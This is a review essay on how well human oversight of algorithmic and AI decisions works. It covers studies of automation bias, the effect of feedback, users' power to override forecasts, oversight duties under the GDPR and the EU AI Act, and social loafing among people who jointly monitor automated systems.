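Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, pursued that last point by re-examining the 74 papers behind the analysis. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never told them which answers were right. Only ten studies gave this kind of feedback in any condition. With feedback, the human–AI combination did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the human and the AI alone. Without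 feedback, it did 0.17 worse. Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its output. In those cases, the combination beat the same benchmark by 0.30 with feedback and fell short of it by 0.31 without.

These differences are promising but uncertain. Only the negative result for explanations without feedback was clearly different from zero. No study randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other factors in the original analysis. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes a less hopeful experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The two findings may be compatible, though, because repeated use is different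 from feedback.

Many real supervisors get poor feedback. A radiologist may eventually learn whether a patient had cancer, but a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps less when it is noisy or late.

Human oversight can fail badly when the automation is wrong, which is when a supervisor is supposed to be most useful. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how urgently patients needed care, with help from an AI that monitored the patients remotely. Accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but it fell sharply when the prediction was wrong.

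Some supervisors do catch errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites an evaluation of software used in Allegheny County, in the United States, to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Staff overrode many of its mistakes. They may have had information about the families that the software lacked, an advantage that participants in laboratory studies rarely have.

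### Does required oversight create false security?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how governments should oversee algorithms, and found that they rarely cite evidence that human oversight works. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials must have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

He first argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, which raises detention rates, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

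Green next argues that oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. One example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult risk-assessment software called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed it without the software. Green replies that if a score must not change a sentence, there is no reason to use it.

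He also argues that oversight protects the wrong people from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If officers discarded 60% of its false matches and kept every true one, about 38 false matches and four true ones would remain out of every 100, so even good supervision can't make such a system safe to rely on.

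Green makes a strong case against assuming that oversight works, but the evidence doesn't fully support his broader recommendation that governments improve or stop using any algorithm that officials regularly need to override. He is right about the Detroit system, but an algorithm can outperform officials on average and still make occasional mistakes that they could spot, as the child-welfare staff apparently did. He accepts that better design might improve oversight, and proposes that agencies show evidence that oversight works and win public approval before they adopt an algorithm.

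The surveys support the first part of the claim about false security, that having a human involved makes the public more comfortable. There is less direct evidence for the second part, that governments then adopt worse algorithms than they otherwise would, although the court cases and official statements Green quotes make it believable.

### What European law requires

Two European laws give oversight a central role. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions. Green warned that, read literally, such laws could let an agency escape the restriction by having an official rubber-stamp each decision. Guidance from European regulators already rejected this workaround, and the EU's Court of Justice made it harder still in a 2023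 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the final decision depends decisively on it. This can be so even when the person who makes the final decision has real power to decide otherwise.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI, such as some systems for hiring or law enforcement, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act also aims to encourage people to adopt trustworthy AI, and In-Mind explains that oversight should contribute to this by first making systems safer. People's trust would then be deserved. If oversight reassures people without making systems safer, it promotes adoption but undermines the aim of reducing risk.

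Article 14 also requires providers to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that companies will respond by just adding a warning to the instructions. The duty explicitly falls only on the provider, but the hospital or employer that uses the system controls the supervisor's workload and training, which can also cause the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a separate duty to give supervisors adequate training and support should also cover automation bias.

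Enforcement would be difficult even on their reading. A single wrong approval can't show that a supervisor was biased, because a careful person might have made the same mistake. Experts could look for patterns in the records, such as approvals made too quickly for a real check. In many cases there is also no agreed right answer. A company might define fair hiring as selecting women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, while a court could apply a different test.

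Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. They interpret this as a choice to protect human autonomy, since the law seems to tolerate supervisors wrongly rejecting the AI's advice more than wrongly following it. But Vaccaro's results suggest that a supervisor who keeps intervening in a system more accurate than they are may well lower its accuracy, and some of the harm would fall on the people affected by the decision.

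Complying with the AI Act doesn't settle whether a decision counts as automated under the GDPR. A bank could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them authority to reject a score. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that its lending decisions could still count as automated under Article 22 if they depended decisively on the score. The GDPR test is closer to what matters for trust, because it depends on how the decision was made and not only on the organisation's safeguards.

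The AI Act's coverage also has a gap. Some systems in sensitive areas can avoid high-risk status if the provider itself judges, before selling them, that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that even a system meant only to support people may sway them, and Article 14 doesn't apply to systems outside the high-risk category.

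Nobody can yet judge how the duty works in practice. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that a change to the Act postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### Benefits other than accuracy

In-Mind argues that lawmakers have focused on using oversight to catch errors, where the evidence for it is weak, and have neglected its other purposes. A supervisor who corrects few errors may still be able to explain a decision, hear an appeal or take account of unusual circumstances. Some people also find it dehumanising to have a machine judge them, however accurate it is.

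These benefits need checking as much as accuracy does. An appeal does little good if the person who hears it can't change the outcome. Green notes that appeals help only people who know about them and have the means to use them, and that they often come after the harm has happened. A patient may also feel reassured that a named doctor is accountable, but blaming the doctor won't fix the problem if the hospital bought poor software and allowed only two minutes per case.

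Where the benefits of human oversight are real, they give patients good reason to prefer a hospital that keeps doctors involved, but not to accept its treatment plans with less thought. A patient who can ask a doctor to explain a plan and change it has, if anything, more reason to raise a doubt.

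## What changes when users are given the power to override?

People are more willing to use an automated system if they can change its output, even slightly. In experiments where they knew no more than the system did, they often changed its predictions and made them a little worse. Letting people adjust a system can still improve accuracy overall, because many people refuse to use a system they can't adjust and then do worse on their own.

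Here the user is the only supervisor. A colleague's check may also make people use advice more, as Zysk et al. tentatively found, but then the colleague has to spot the errors.

### Delegating a prediction or keeping the last word

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) compared full delegation to a statistical model with a right to adjust the model's predictions. The task and the model came from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). The 292 participants, a little over half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, used nine facts about each of 20 American high school students, such as family socio-economic status and favourite subject, to predict the student's percentile on a national maths test. A student at the 70th percentile scored higher than 70% of test-takers.

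Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to get estimates from the statistical model or from another person who had done the task in an earlier session. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Without telling participants, they had also picked human estimates that were within two percentiles of the model's for every student, so any preference for one source had to come from its label.

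The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to delegate fully, so that the chosen source's estimate became their prediction. The other 184 saw the estimate already filled in and could submit it or change it by any amount. Everyone received 5 Swiss francs for taking part and a bonus based on one randomly drawn prediction. The bonus was 15 francs if the prediction was within 5 percentiles of the truth, fell by 3 francs for each further 5 percentiles, and was zero beyond 25. Participants therefore had a reason to change an estimate only if they thought they could improve it. They did not learn during the experiment how accurate their predictions were.

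Sele and Chugunova also told people who could adjust, in advance, that they had a 40% chance of getting the source they had not chosen. This let the researchers test whether people are better at correcting a source they prefer, and they found no sign of it. It also made a choice matter less in this group than in the delegation group. If that had made people choose carelessly, their choices should have been closer to an even split, but they were further from one.

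| Comparison | Result | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm: full delegation v able to adjust | 66% v about 73% | Yes (p = .01) |
| Confidence in the submitted predictions, out of 100: full delegation v able to adjust | 41 v 48 | Yes (p = .008) |
| Average error in percentiles: full delegation v able to adjust | 17.4 v 18.0 | Yes (p = .04) |
| Average error when able to adjust: algorithm's estimates v human's estimates | 18.3 v 17.7 | No |
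| Estimates that people changed: smaller errors v largest errors | 64% v 60% | Yes (p = .02) |
| Average change in percentiles, when people made one: smaller errors v largest errors | 11.3 v 9.6 | Yes (p < .001) |

Most people preferred the algorithm even when they couldn't adjust its estimates, so this experiment shows no algorithm aversion to overcome. Letting people adjust the estimates made the preference somewhat stronger. The p-value for that result is about what a test would give if it treated all 1,168 choices as independent, although each person made four. If Sele and Chugunova calculated it that way, the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. They do report the same result from a regression controlling for demographic characteristics.

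The right to adjust also made people more confident in predictions that were slightly less accurate. The difference in accuracy was only 0.6 of a percentile, against a typical error of about 18, so it would matter little in practice. But supervision did not improve accuracy, even though participants had money at stake and strongly favoured human oversight. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they rated how often a human should monitor important algorithmic decisions at 75 on average.

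### What people did with the power

Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't simply accepting them. They were about equally likely to change the algorithm's estimates and the human's, but when they made a change, they moved the algorithm's by about 0.9 percentiles less (roughly 10.5 against 11.4). Sele and Chugunova regard this small difference as a form of automation bias, since the algorithm's and the human's estimates were nearly identical. In a blog post for Oxford's law faculty, they wrote that people were "less likely" to adjust algorithmic recommendations, but their paper supports only the claim that people made smaller adjustments to them.

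Frequent adjusting can lower accuracy. Suppose someone moves an estimate by 11 percentiles and gets the direction right half the time. If the estimate was off by 30, the new error is either 19 or 41, so the average error is still 30. If the estimate was off by only 3, a move in the right direction overshoots and leaves an error of 8, while a move in the wrong direction leaves 14. The average error rises from 3 to 11.

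Guesswork therefore does its damage on estimates that were nearly right. When a change is smaller than the error, a person gains on average if they get the direction right more than half the time. When the change is larger than the error, the required success rate is:

success rate needed = size of change / (2 × size of error)

When an estimate is off by 8 points, an 11-point change must go in the right direction at least 69% of the time (11/16) to avoid increasing the average error. When the estimate is off by less than 5.5 points, an 11-point change always makes it worse. A good supervisor would leave most estimates alone and save large changes for the worst ones, but participants did slightly the opposite.

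### Why the largest errors went uncorrected

Sele and Chugunova counted the worst quarter of estimates, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as large errors. They conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". But participants had little chance of recognising large errors, because they saw the same nine facts that the model used. If a model has used those facts well, its largest errors will mostly come from things the profile leaves out, such as talent that a student's background doesn't suggest or a good student's illness that day.

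CNIL (2024), the French data-protection authority, argues in a review of research on human supervision that such supervision works only if the human can fully assess the output. "Fully" may be too strict, since a patient can notice that a dose is ten times last week's without checking the rest of the plan. The maths predictions contained no error that obvious.

The lack of an independent estimate also made the task harder. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people's forecasts differed from the model's by an average of 18.7 percentiles when they hadn't seen the model's forecasts, and by 8.2 when they saw them first and could change them as much as they liked. The model was more accurate than most people, so staying close to it improved their results. But a large gap between a person's own answer and the machine's is a useful warning, and people who start from the machine's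 answer may never notice the gap.

Feedback might have helped participants learn what kinds of student the model misjudged. A patient who changes a dose at least sees the next week's blood pressure readings, although these vary for many reasons.

None of this explains why people changed the worst estimates *less* than the others, but difficulty may be part of the reason. In a doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, Zhang reports experiments in which people relied too much on AI recommendations, particularly when decisions were hard and after repeated use of the AI. If the students with the worst estimates were also the hardest for people to judge, participants may have been least willing to trust their own judgment about those students.

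A few unusual student profiles could also explain the gap between 64% and 60%. Every participant saw the same 20 students, so the worst quarter of the estimates came from only about five of them, and Sele and Chugunova found that people were less likely to change very high or very low estimates. The result also held when they analysed the size of the error without a cut-off, but that analysis relied on the same 20 students. The finding that people failed to target large errors seems solid for this task, but it would take a test with many more cases to show that people generally correct large errors less than small ones.

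### How much control do people need?

In a laboratory experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues let 288 people choose between using a model's forecasts and relying entirely on their own. They told participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it. Others could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

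A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could move the model's forecasts. They apparently wanted some control, but not much. Almost as many chose the model when the limit was 2 percentiles as when it was 10. Those who chose it used only part of the allowed range, moving its forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5, and 1.3 when it was 2.

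*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a new task and an analysis plan published in advance. The 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day, with help from a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. The effect of control reappeared but was smaller than in the original laboratory experiment.

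| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Chose the algorithm when unable to change it | Chose the algorithm when able to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | Own forecasts | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (10 of 20 forecasts) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | Own forecasts | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Own forecasts | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bikes) |
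| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's estimates | 66% | About 73% (by any amount) |

The effect in the last row is much smaller, probably because participants in that experiment never had to give up their own judgement in favour of a machine's. They got an estimate from somebody or something else either way.

Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people value control over another person's forecasts, not just an algorithm's. In a supplementary experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm's from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%. If control makes both sources about equally more attractive, it shouldn't change people's preference between them, yet Sele and Chugunova found a 7-point shift. People may feel a greater need for an override when the source is a machine, or the shift, which is the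 least secure of the four results, may partly be luck.

*Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) found across three experiments that people who could adjust a system's recommendations trusted it more, felt they understood it better and complied with it more. These results suggest that people may depart less from a recommendation when they are free to do so.

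Explanations look like a weaker substitute for control. Westphal and colleagues found that explanations could reduce trust and compliance because they made the task more complex for some users. Bohlen and colleagues showed half their participants charts of how the model used each fact. With the charts, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants may not have studied the charts. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a project whose researchers assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, then found from their data that this was wrong.

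### Does control help or harm accuracy?

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people did better when they could adjust the model, while Sele and Chugunova found that people did worse. The findings are compatible because the people who couldn't adjust the model had different options in each study. In the first two experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, these people could reject the model, and many did and then forecast badly on their own. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, they had to accept a fairly good estimate.

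A third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 818 people, supports this account. In the first round, participants who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made significantly smaller errors than those who could adjust them freely, much as in the Zurich experiment. The errors of people who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles fell in between and weren't significantly different from those of the group that couldn't adjust them.

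In the second round, participants chose their own method after learning what their average error had been. Those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2 percentiles on average, compared with 17.9 for those who made limited adjustments, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. Because participants chose their own method, these averages alone can't show that the method caused the differences. But the researchers had randomly assigned participants to be offered either limited or free adjustment as one of their options, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors.

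These figures allow a rough estimate of how much user control improves accuracy. If 47% of people accept a model they can't change, as in the online experiment, and the rest forecast alone, the second-round errors imply an average error of about 21.5 percentiles across everyone. If limited control raises acceptance to 70%, the average falls to about 19.9. Forcing everyone to use the model unchanged would lower it to 18.2. A company that can impose its software on its staff might therefore get the most accurate forecasts by allowing no overrides. A clinic can't do that with patients, who can choose not to take their tablets.

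Forcing people to use a model unchanged may also make them less willing to use it later. After the first round, participants who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied than those who had not, and they rated its accuracy more highly relative to their own. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of the forced group. Some of this difference may be because the forced group had never made their own forecasts, so they had no feedback on how poor their judgement was.

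### An override that nobody uses

People may trust automation more when they can overrule it, even if they never do. Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022) report this in *EMMI*, a project on automated driving, and cite as evidence a 2016 paper by Schaefer and Straub on removing the steering wheel and pedals from driverless vehicles. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

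It would be reasonable for passengers to trust a car more when they can stop it, because they have less to fear from its mistakes. But being able to stop the car is not evidence that its software drives well. Zoellick (2021) noticed a similar ambiguity in focus groups on automated buses. Theories of trust tend to treat control and trust as opposites, since a person who controls the outcome has less need to trust anyone, but the participants saw control as a way to increase trust. A questionnaire whose only question is "Do you trust this car?" can't separate confidence in the software from confidence in being able to stop the car.

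There is little direct evidence on this question. In the TU Delft master's thesis *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti put 36 people through three virtual-reality drives in a fully autonomous car, some of which offered buttons for alerting the car or intervening. Participants who liked the buttons reported significantly more trust than the others. They also intervened less often, but that difference was not significant. Because Avgousti compared people by their opinion of the buttons, people who already trusted the car may simply have viewed everything in it more favorably, including the buttons.

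Passengers seem to notice such controls. *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* describes interviews and questionnaires with 119 people who rode a shuttle in Berlin. The riders linked their sense of safety to the emergency button, the low speed and several other features. The University of Michigan-Dearborn describes a study by Waung and McAuslan in which people trusted an automated vehicle least when its maker stressed getting to market quickly and passengers had little control. Giving passengers more control offset their worry about the maker's haste.

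That last result is a little troubling, because a control makes up for a rushed design only if the passenger can use it well. Oetermann and colleagues warn that taking over from automation is mentally demanding and can endanger road safety. Passengers who haven't been following the road may not know what to do. If they never press the button, and couldn't use it properly if they needed to, they are close to being nominal supervisors themselves.

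### When the user knows something the system doesn't

The loss of accuracy in the Zurich experiment doesn't show that a human in the loop generally makes decisions worse. The participants were mostly students with no expertise in American schools, and they had no information about each student that the model lacked. Sele and Chugunova accept that experts might do better, but they aren't certain, because experts may also give good recommendations less weight than laypeople do.

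There is stronger reason to expect useful overrides when users have information that the algorithm lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues note that if this information is important, large adjustments by forecasters can increase accuracy, and tight limits on adjustments may do harm. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites case studies in which managers identified and corrected poor statistical forecasts, and research which found that people don't always pick the best forecasting model but are good at avoiding the worst ones.

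Some people improved on the model even without extra information. In the bike-rental experiment, 68 of the 280 participants beat it, and 67 of those had seen its predictions. At most 165 people could both see the predictions and change them, so about two in five of them beat the model. Some were surely lucky, since even random changes will sometimes improve a set of 20 predictions. On average, people who could change the predictions freely were off by 100 bikes, more than the model's usual error of 80.

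The relevance of the user's information matters more than the amount. Suppose a patient knows that their blood-pressure readings are wrong because the monitor's cuff was loose for most of the week. The software can't detect this, so the patient has good reason to reject its plan. A patient who merely feels that the dose is a bit high is in much the same position as the students in Zurich.

This makes limits on overriding hard to set. A cap on the size of changes stops people from spoiling good outputs, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that people barely mind it. But under a 10-percentile cap, a forecast that is off by 30 percentiles will still be off by at least 20. Similarly, a patient who could change a dose by at most a tenth could not refuse a drug they were allergic to.

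## Does a second person watching make each watcher less likely to step in?

It often does. In several laboratory experiments, people who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less than people who monitored it alone, and pairs caught few, if any, more failures than one person did. The drop in checking disappeared when partners expected feedback on their individual performance.

Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. Even people who aren't lazy may do it, because if one careful person can catch every error, a second person's effort may seem to add nothing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), drawing on a 1993 review by Karau and Williams, write in *Lean back or lean in?* that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when their partner is good at it, and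 when both partners do the same work. A nurse and a patient who check the same reliable treatment plans could easily meet most of these conditions.

The presence of others can also make people try harder, especially on simple and familiar tasks. Skitka cites research showing this, but also a 1989 experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. It was therefore unclear in advance which effect would be stronger when two people monitor automation.

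### What a second watcher could add

Suppose a nurse watching an infusion pump notices 70% of its failures. If a second nurse joins her, each still notices 70%, and their misses are independent, then 9% of the failures (0.30 × 0.30) get past both nurses and the pair catches 91%. Engineers use the same reasoning when they install a backup component, but nurses, unlike components, know about each other and may watch less closely as a result.

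If both nurses relax, the benefit shrinks:

share the pair catches = 1 − (1 − share each nurse catches)²

The pair does no better than one nurse alone if each nurse's detection rate falls to 1 − √0.30, or about 45%. Loafing therefore has to cut each nurse's detection rate by more than a third before adding a second nurse stops helping.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a calculation by Scott Sagan, who wrote about guarding nuclear facilities. He assumed that each extra person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, and found that teams of two or three beat one person but larger teams do worse. The nurses would show the same pattern if each added person lowered everyone's rate by 15 percentage points.

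| Nurses watching | Failures each nurse notices | Failures at least one nurse notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 78% |
| 4 | 25% | 68% |

Shared blind spots reduce the gain further. Suppose a fifth of the pump's failures never show on its display, so neither nurse can notice them. A nurse who catches 70% of all failures then catches 87.5% of the visible ones. Even without any loafing, two such nurses would catch 79% of all failures instead of 91%. It would also take less loafing to cancel the benefit, because the pair would do no better than one nurse working alone once each caught only about 52% of all failures.

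### Two-person crews

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka et al. (2000) tested whether a second crew member reduces the errors people make with automation. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 48 students did her simplified flying task alone and 96 did it in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the gauges and map while working through multiplication problems.

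On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Crews did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. If a person working alone missed about 31% of the events, two equally alert and independent watchers would both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. A difference of more than one event should have been easy to detect with 48 crews and 48 individuals, so the lack of a significant difference is good evidence that the second person helped much less than an independent watcher would have.

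This result is weaker evidence of loafing because the researchers did not measure how closely each person monitored the gauges, and the co-pilots had other work to do. A co-pilot who noticed a problem also had to get the pilot to press the button before the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Some crews may have missed events because they communicated too slowly.

Training helped more than a second person did. Participants who learned about both kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training. But neither this training nor telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions reduced the number of unannounced events they missed.

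Cymek and colleagues also cite a 2001 paper on aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and others, which reported no obvious advantage for teams over individuals. This paper adds less evidence than it seems to. Skitka notes that the NASA simulation run alongside her experiment used only two-person crews. The 2001 paper probably describes that simulation, and if so, its comparison with people working alone must depend on data from other experiments.

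### Two people checking the same automation

Researchers can't tell loafing from poor communication without counting how often each person checks. Domeinski and others did this in 2007, comparing people who believed they were monitoring an automated system alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. Those who believed they had a crewmate checked less and were more likely to miss failures. But Cymek and colleagues point out that the researchers did not compare a pair's combined performance with one person's, and that people working alone did so well that a pair could not have done much better.

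Cymek and colleagues made that comparison with 36 people, nearly all of them students. Participants spent 48 minutes in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic and exchanged coolant while an automated system made 144 diagnoses of the plant's reaction chambers. Participants could check each diagnosis by clicking on two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. Some worked alone. Others learned that a partner behind a partition was checking the same diagnoses, and that only their joint result would count. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how much participants checked the diagnoses but not whether they would detect a wrong one.

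*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reported two further experiments that did include failures. Cymek told some participants with partners that only the team's performance would count, while others expected individual feedback afterwards.

| Experiment | Did each partner check less than a person alone? | Did each partner find fewer failures? | Did the pair beat one person? |
|---|---|---|---|
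| Domeinski and others | Yes | Yes | Not compared |
| Cymek and colleagues | Yes (85 full checks v 112) | No failures occurred | Unclear (125 checks v 112, p = .18) |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, team result only | Yes | Yes (25% fewer) | No |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, individual feedback expected | No clear difference | No clear difference | Yes |

In the experiment without failures, people working alone checked 78% of the diagnoses and people with a partner checked 59%. If both partners had kept checking 78%, independently of each other, at least one of them would have checked about 137 of the 144 diagnoses. The pairs checked 125, so loafing seems to have removed about half of the possible gain from adding a second person.

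Cymek and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. The pairs covered 13 more diagnoses than people working alone, and the study had too few pairs to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The reported degrees of freedom also suggest that the researchers entered each pair's total twice, once for each member, which would make the sample look larger than it was.

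The trend over time is more worrying. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more, while people with partners checked slightly less. Pairs checked clearly more for about the first eight minutes, but the difference nearly vanished for most of the remaining 40 minutes. A real work shift lasts much longer, and this experiment doesn't show whether the decline would continue.

The 2018 experiments are stronger evidence because they measured detection. However, a 25% drop in each partner's detection rate doesn't by itself explain why pairs did no better than one person. If partners miss failures independently, a drop of that size cancels the benefit of a second person only when someone working alone finds at least 89% of failures. At 89%, each partner would find 67%, and the pair together would find 89%. So either people working alone found nearly all the failures, or partners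 tended to miss the same ones.

The most useful result is the effect of individual feedback. Participants expected the feedback only after the experiment, so they couldn't have used it to learn the task. Knowing that someone would assess their individual work was apparently enough to keep them checking. Answering to a superior might have a similar effect, but a superior also has preferences about what people should do.

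Partners can also check one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected the quality of chemical products. When the second inspectors saw that the first was almost perfect, they checked less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

Checking less was partly reasonable, since there was little left to find. Suppose the first inspector catches 95 of 100 defects. A second inspector who catches 70% of the rest finds 3.5 more, while one whose rate has fallen to 45% finds 2.25, a difference of only about one defect in 100. If the first inspector has a bad day and catches only 60, the same fall in the second inspector's rate means ten more missed defects. The first inspector might also check less carefully because someone else will check afterwards, and then both would miss more.

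### A robot as the partner

*Lean back or lean in?* describes an experiment in which 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while the others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked, and had to find anything it missed. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects.

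Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.3. But the two groups uncovered similar areas of each board and spent similar amounts of time on it. The researchers suggest that students who worked with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, researchers can fail to detect loafing if they only count how often people check.

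This result is less secure than the finding that human partners check less. The reported p-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, but the evidence is still modest. Practice could also explain the difference, because the students working alone had spent most of the session finding unmarked defects while the others saw defects already marked. Another possible explanation is ordinary complacency rather than a social effect, since people may stop looking hard after a machine has been right for an hour.

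Even so, the human and robot together did much better than a person alone. The robot found 91 of the 96 defects and its partners found an average of 3.3 of the other five, for a total of about 98% if they left its correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 80%. The researchers had scripted the robot's performance, so it couldn't get worse because a human was also checking, whereas the performance of two human inspectors could.

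More recent work extends the idea from partners to advice. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* that people may "loaf" by following a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to think them through. This overlaps heavily with automation bias and can happen to someone working alone. It seems worth separating from reliance on a colleague, because feedback on each person's contribution addresses that reliance but may do less for someone who believes the machine is right.

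### When the user can see the second person's judgement

The partners in the chemical-plant experiment couldn't talk or see each other's conclusions. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) instead studied people who saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation. Participants recruited online judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The AI judged 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw another online worker's judgement.

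Seeing a second opinion made people override the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. With the peers who agreed with the AI most often, people followed its wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often, but they also rejected its right answers about 6 points more often. Over 20 reviews in which the AI was wrong 5 times, that would mean 0.6 more correct overrides and 0.9 more mistaken ones. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. If these effects stayed the same size, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a third of the time.

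The quality of the second opinions matters here. Judging by how often peers agreed with the AI's right and wrong answers, the peers who agreed most were right about 72% of the time, and those who agreed least were right about 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. A doctor's second opinion on a treatment plan should be more accurate.

But in a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues described the same second opinions as coming either from another worker or from another AI, and found no significant difference in how much people relied on the first AI. How often the two sources disagreed mattered more. The researchers suggest that people may use disagreement as a rough sign that the AI is unreliable, without working out which source is right in each case.

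This result is hard to apply to careful decision-makers, because most participants can't have read the reviews properly. The 20 reviews were 280 to 300 words each, nearly 6,000 words in total, yet the median participant in the first experiment finished in 176 seconds. Participants may have relied on the displayed answers because they were skimming, and a patient considering a drug might respond quite differently.

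In a third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues gave second opinions only on request. About a third of those offered the option used it at least once. The 31 people who requested opinions from the high-agreement peers followed wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people who had no such option. They did not reject significantly more right answers. This is promising, but the researchers selected these people after the experiment because they had asked for help, and matching them with others on education and other traits can't remove every difference. Overall, people offered the option still rejected more right answers, and the fall in following wrong answers was not significant.

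A visible second opinion therefore seems to have the opposite effect from a silent partner, making people more willing to step in, though not better at choosing when. Visibility may not be the only reason, because participants in the film-review experiments also made the final decision themselves and earned a bonus for their own accuracy, so they couldn't leave the responsibility to a partner.

### When the loss should be small

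Loafing should be weakest when others can see what each person contributed, and the feedback result supports this directly. A hospital could record which nurse opened the pump's readings, but the circuit-board experiment suggests that people can carry out checks without noticing much. Feedback on the failures each nurse caught or missed would be better, because it would be harder to do well by opening the readings without paying attention to them.

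Giving people separate tasks should also help. If one nurse watches the pump and another watches the patient's heart monitor, neither can assume that the other is covering for her. But then only one person is watching for each failure. In the earlier example, two nurses who each paid slightly less attention together still caught 80% of the pump's failures, while one nurse paying full attention caught 70%. The same trade-off arises when a company removes the second test driver from an automated car.

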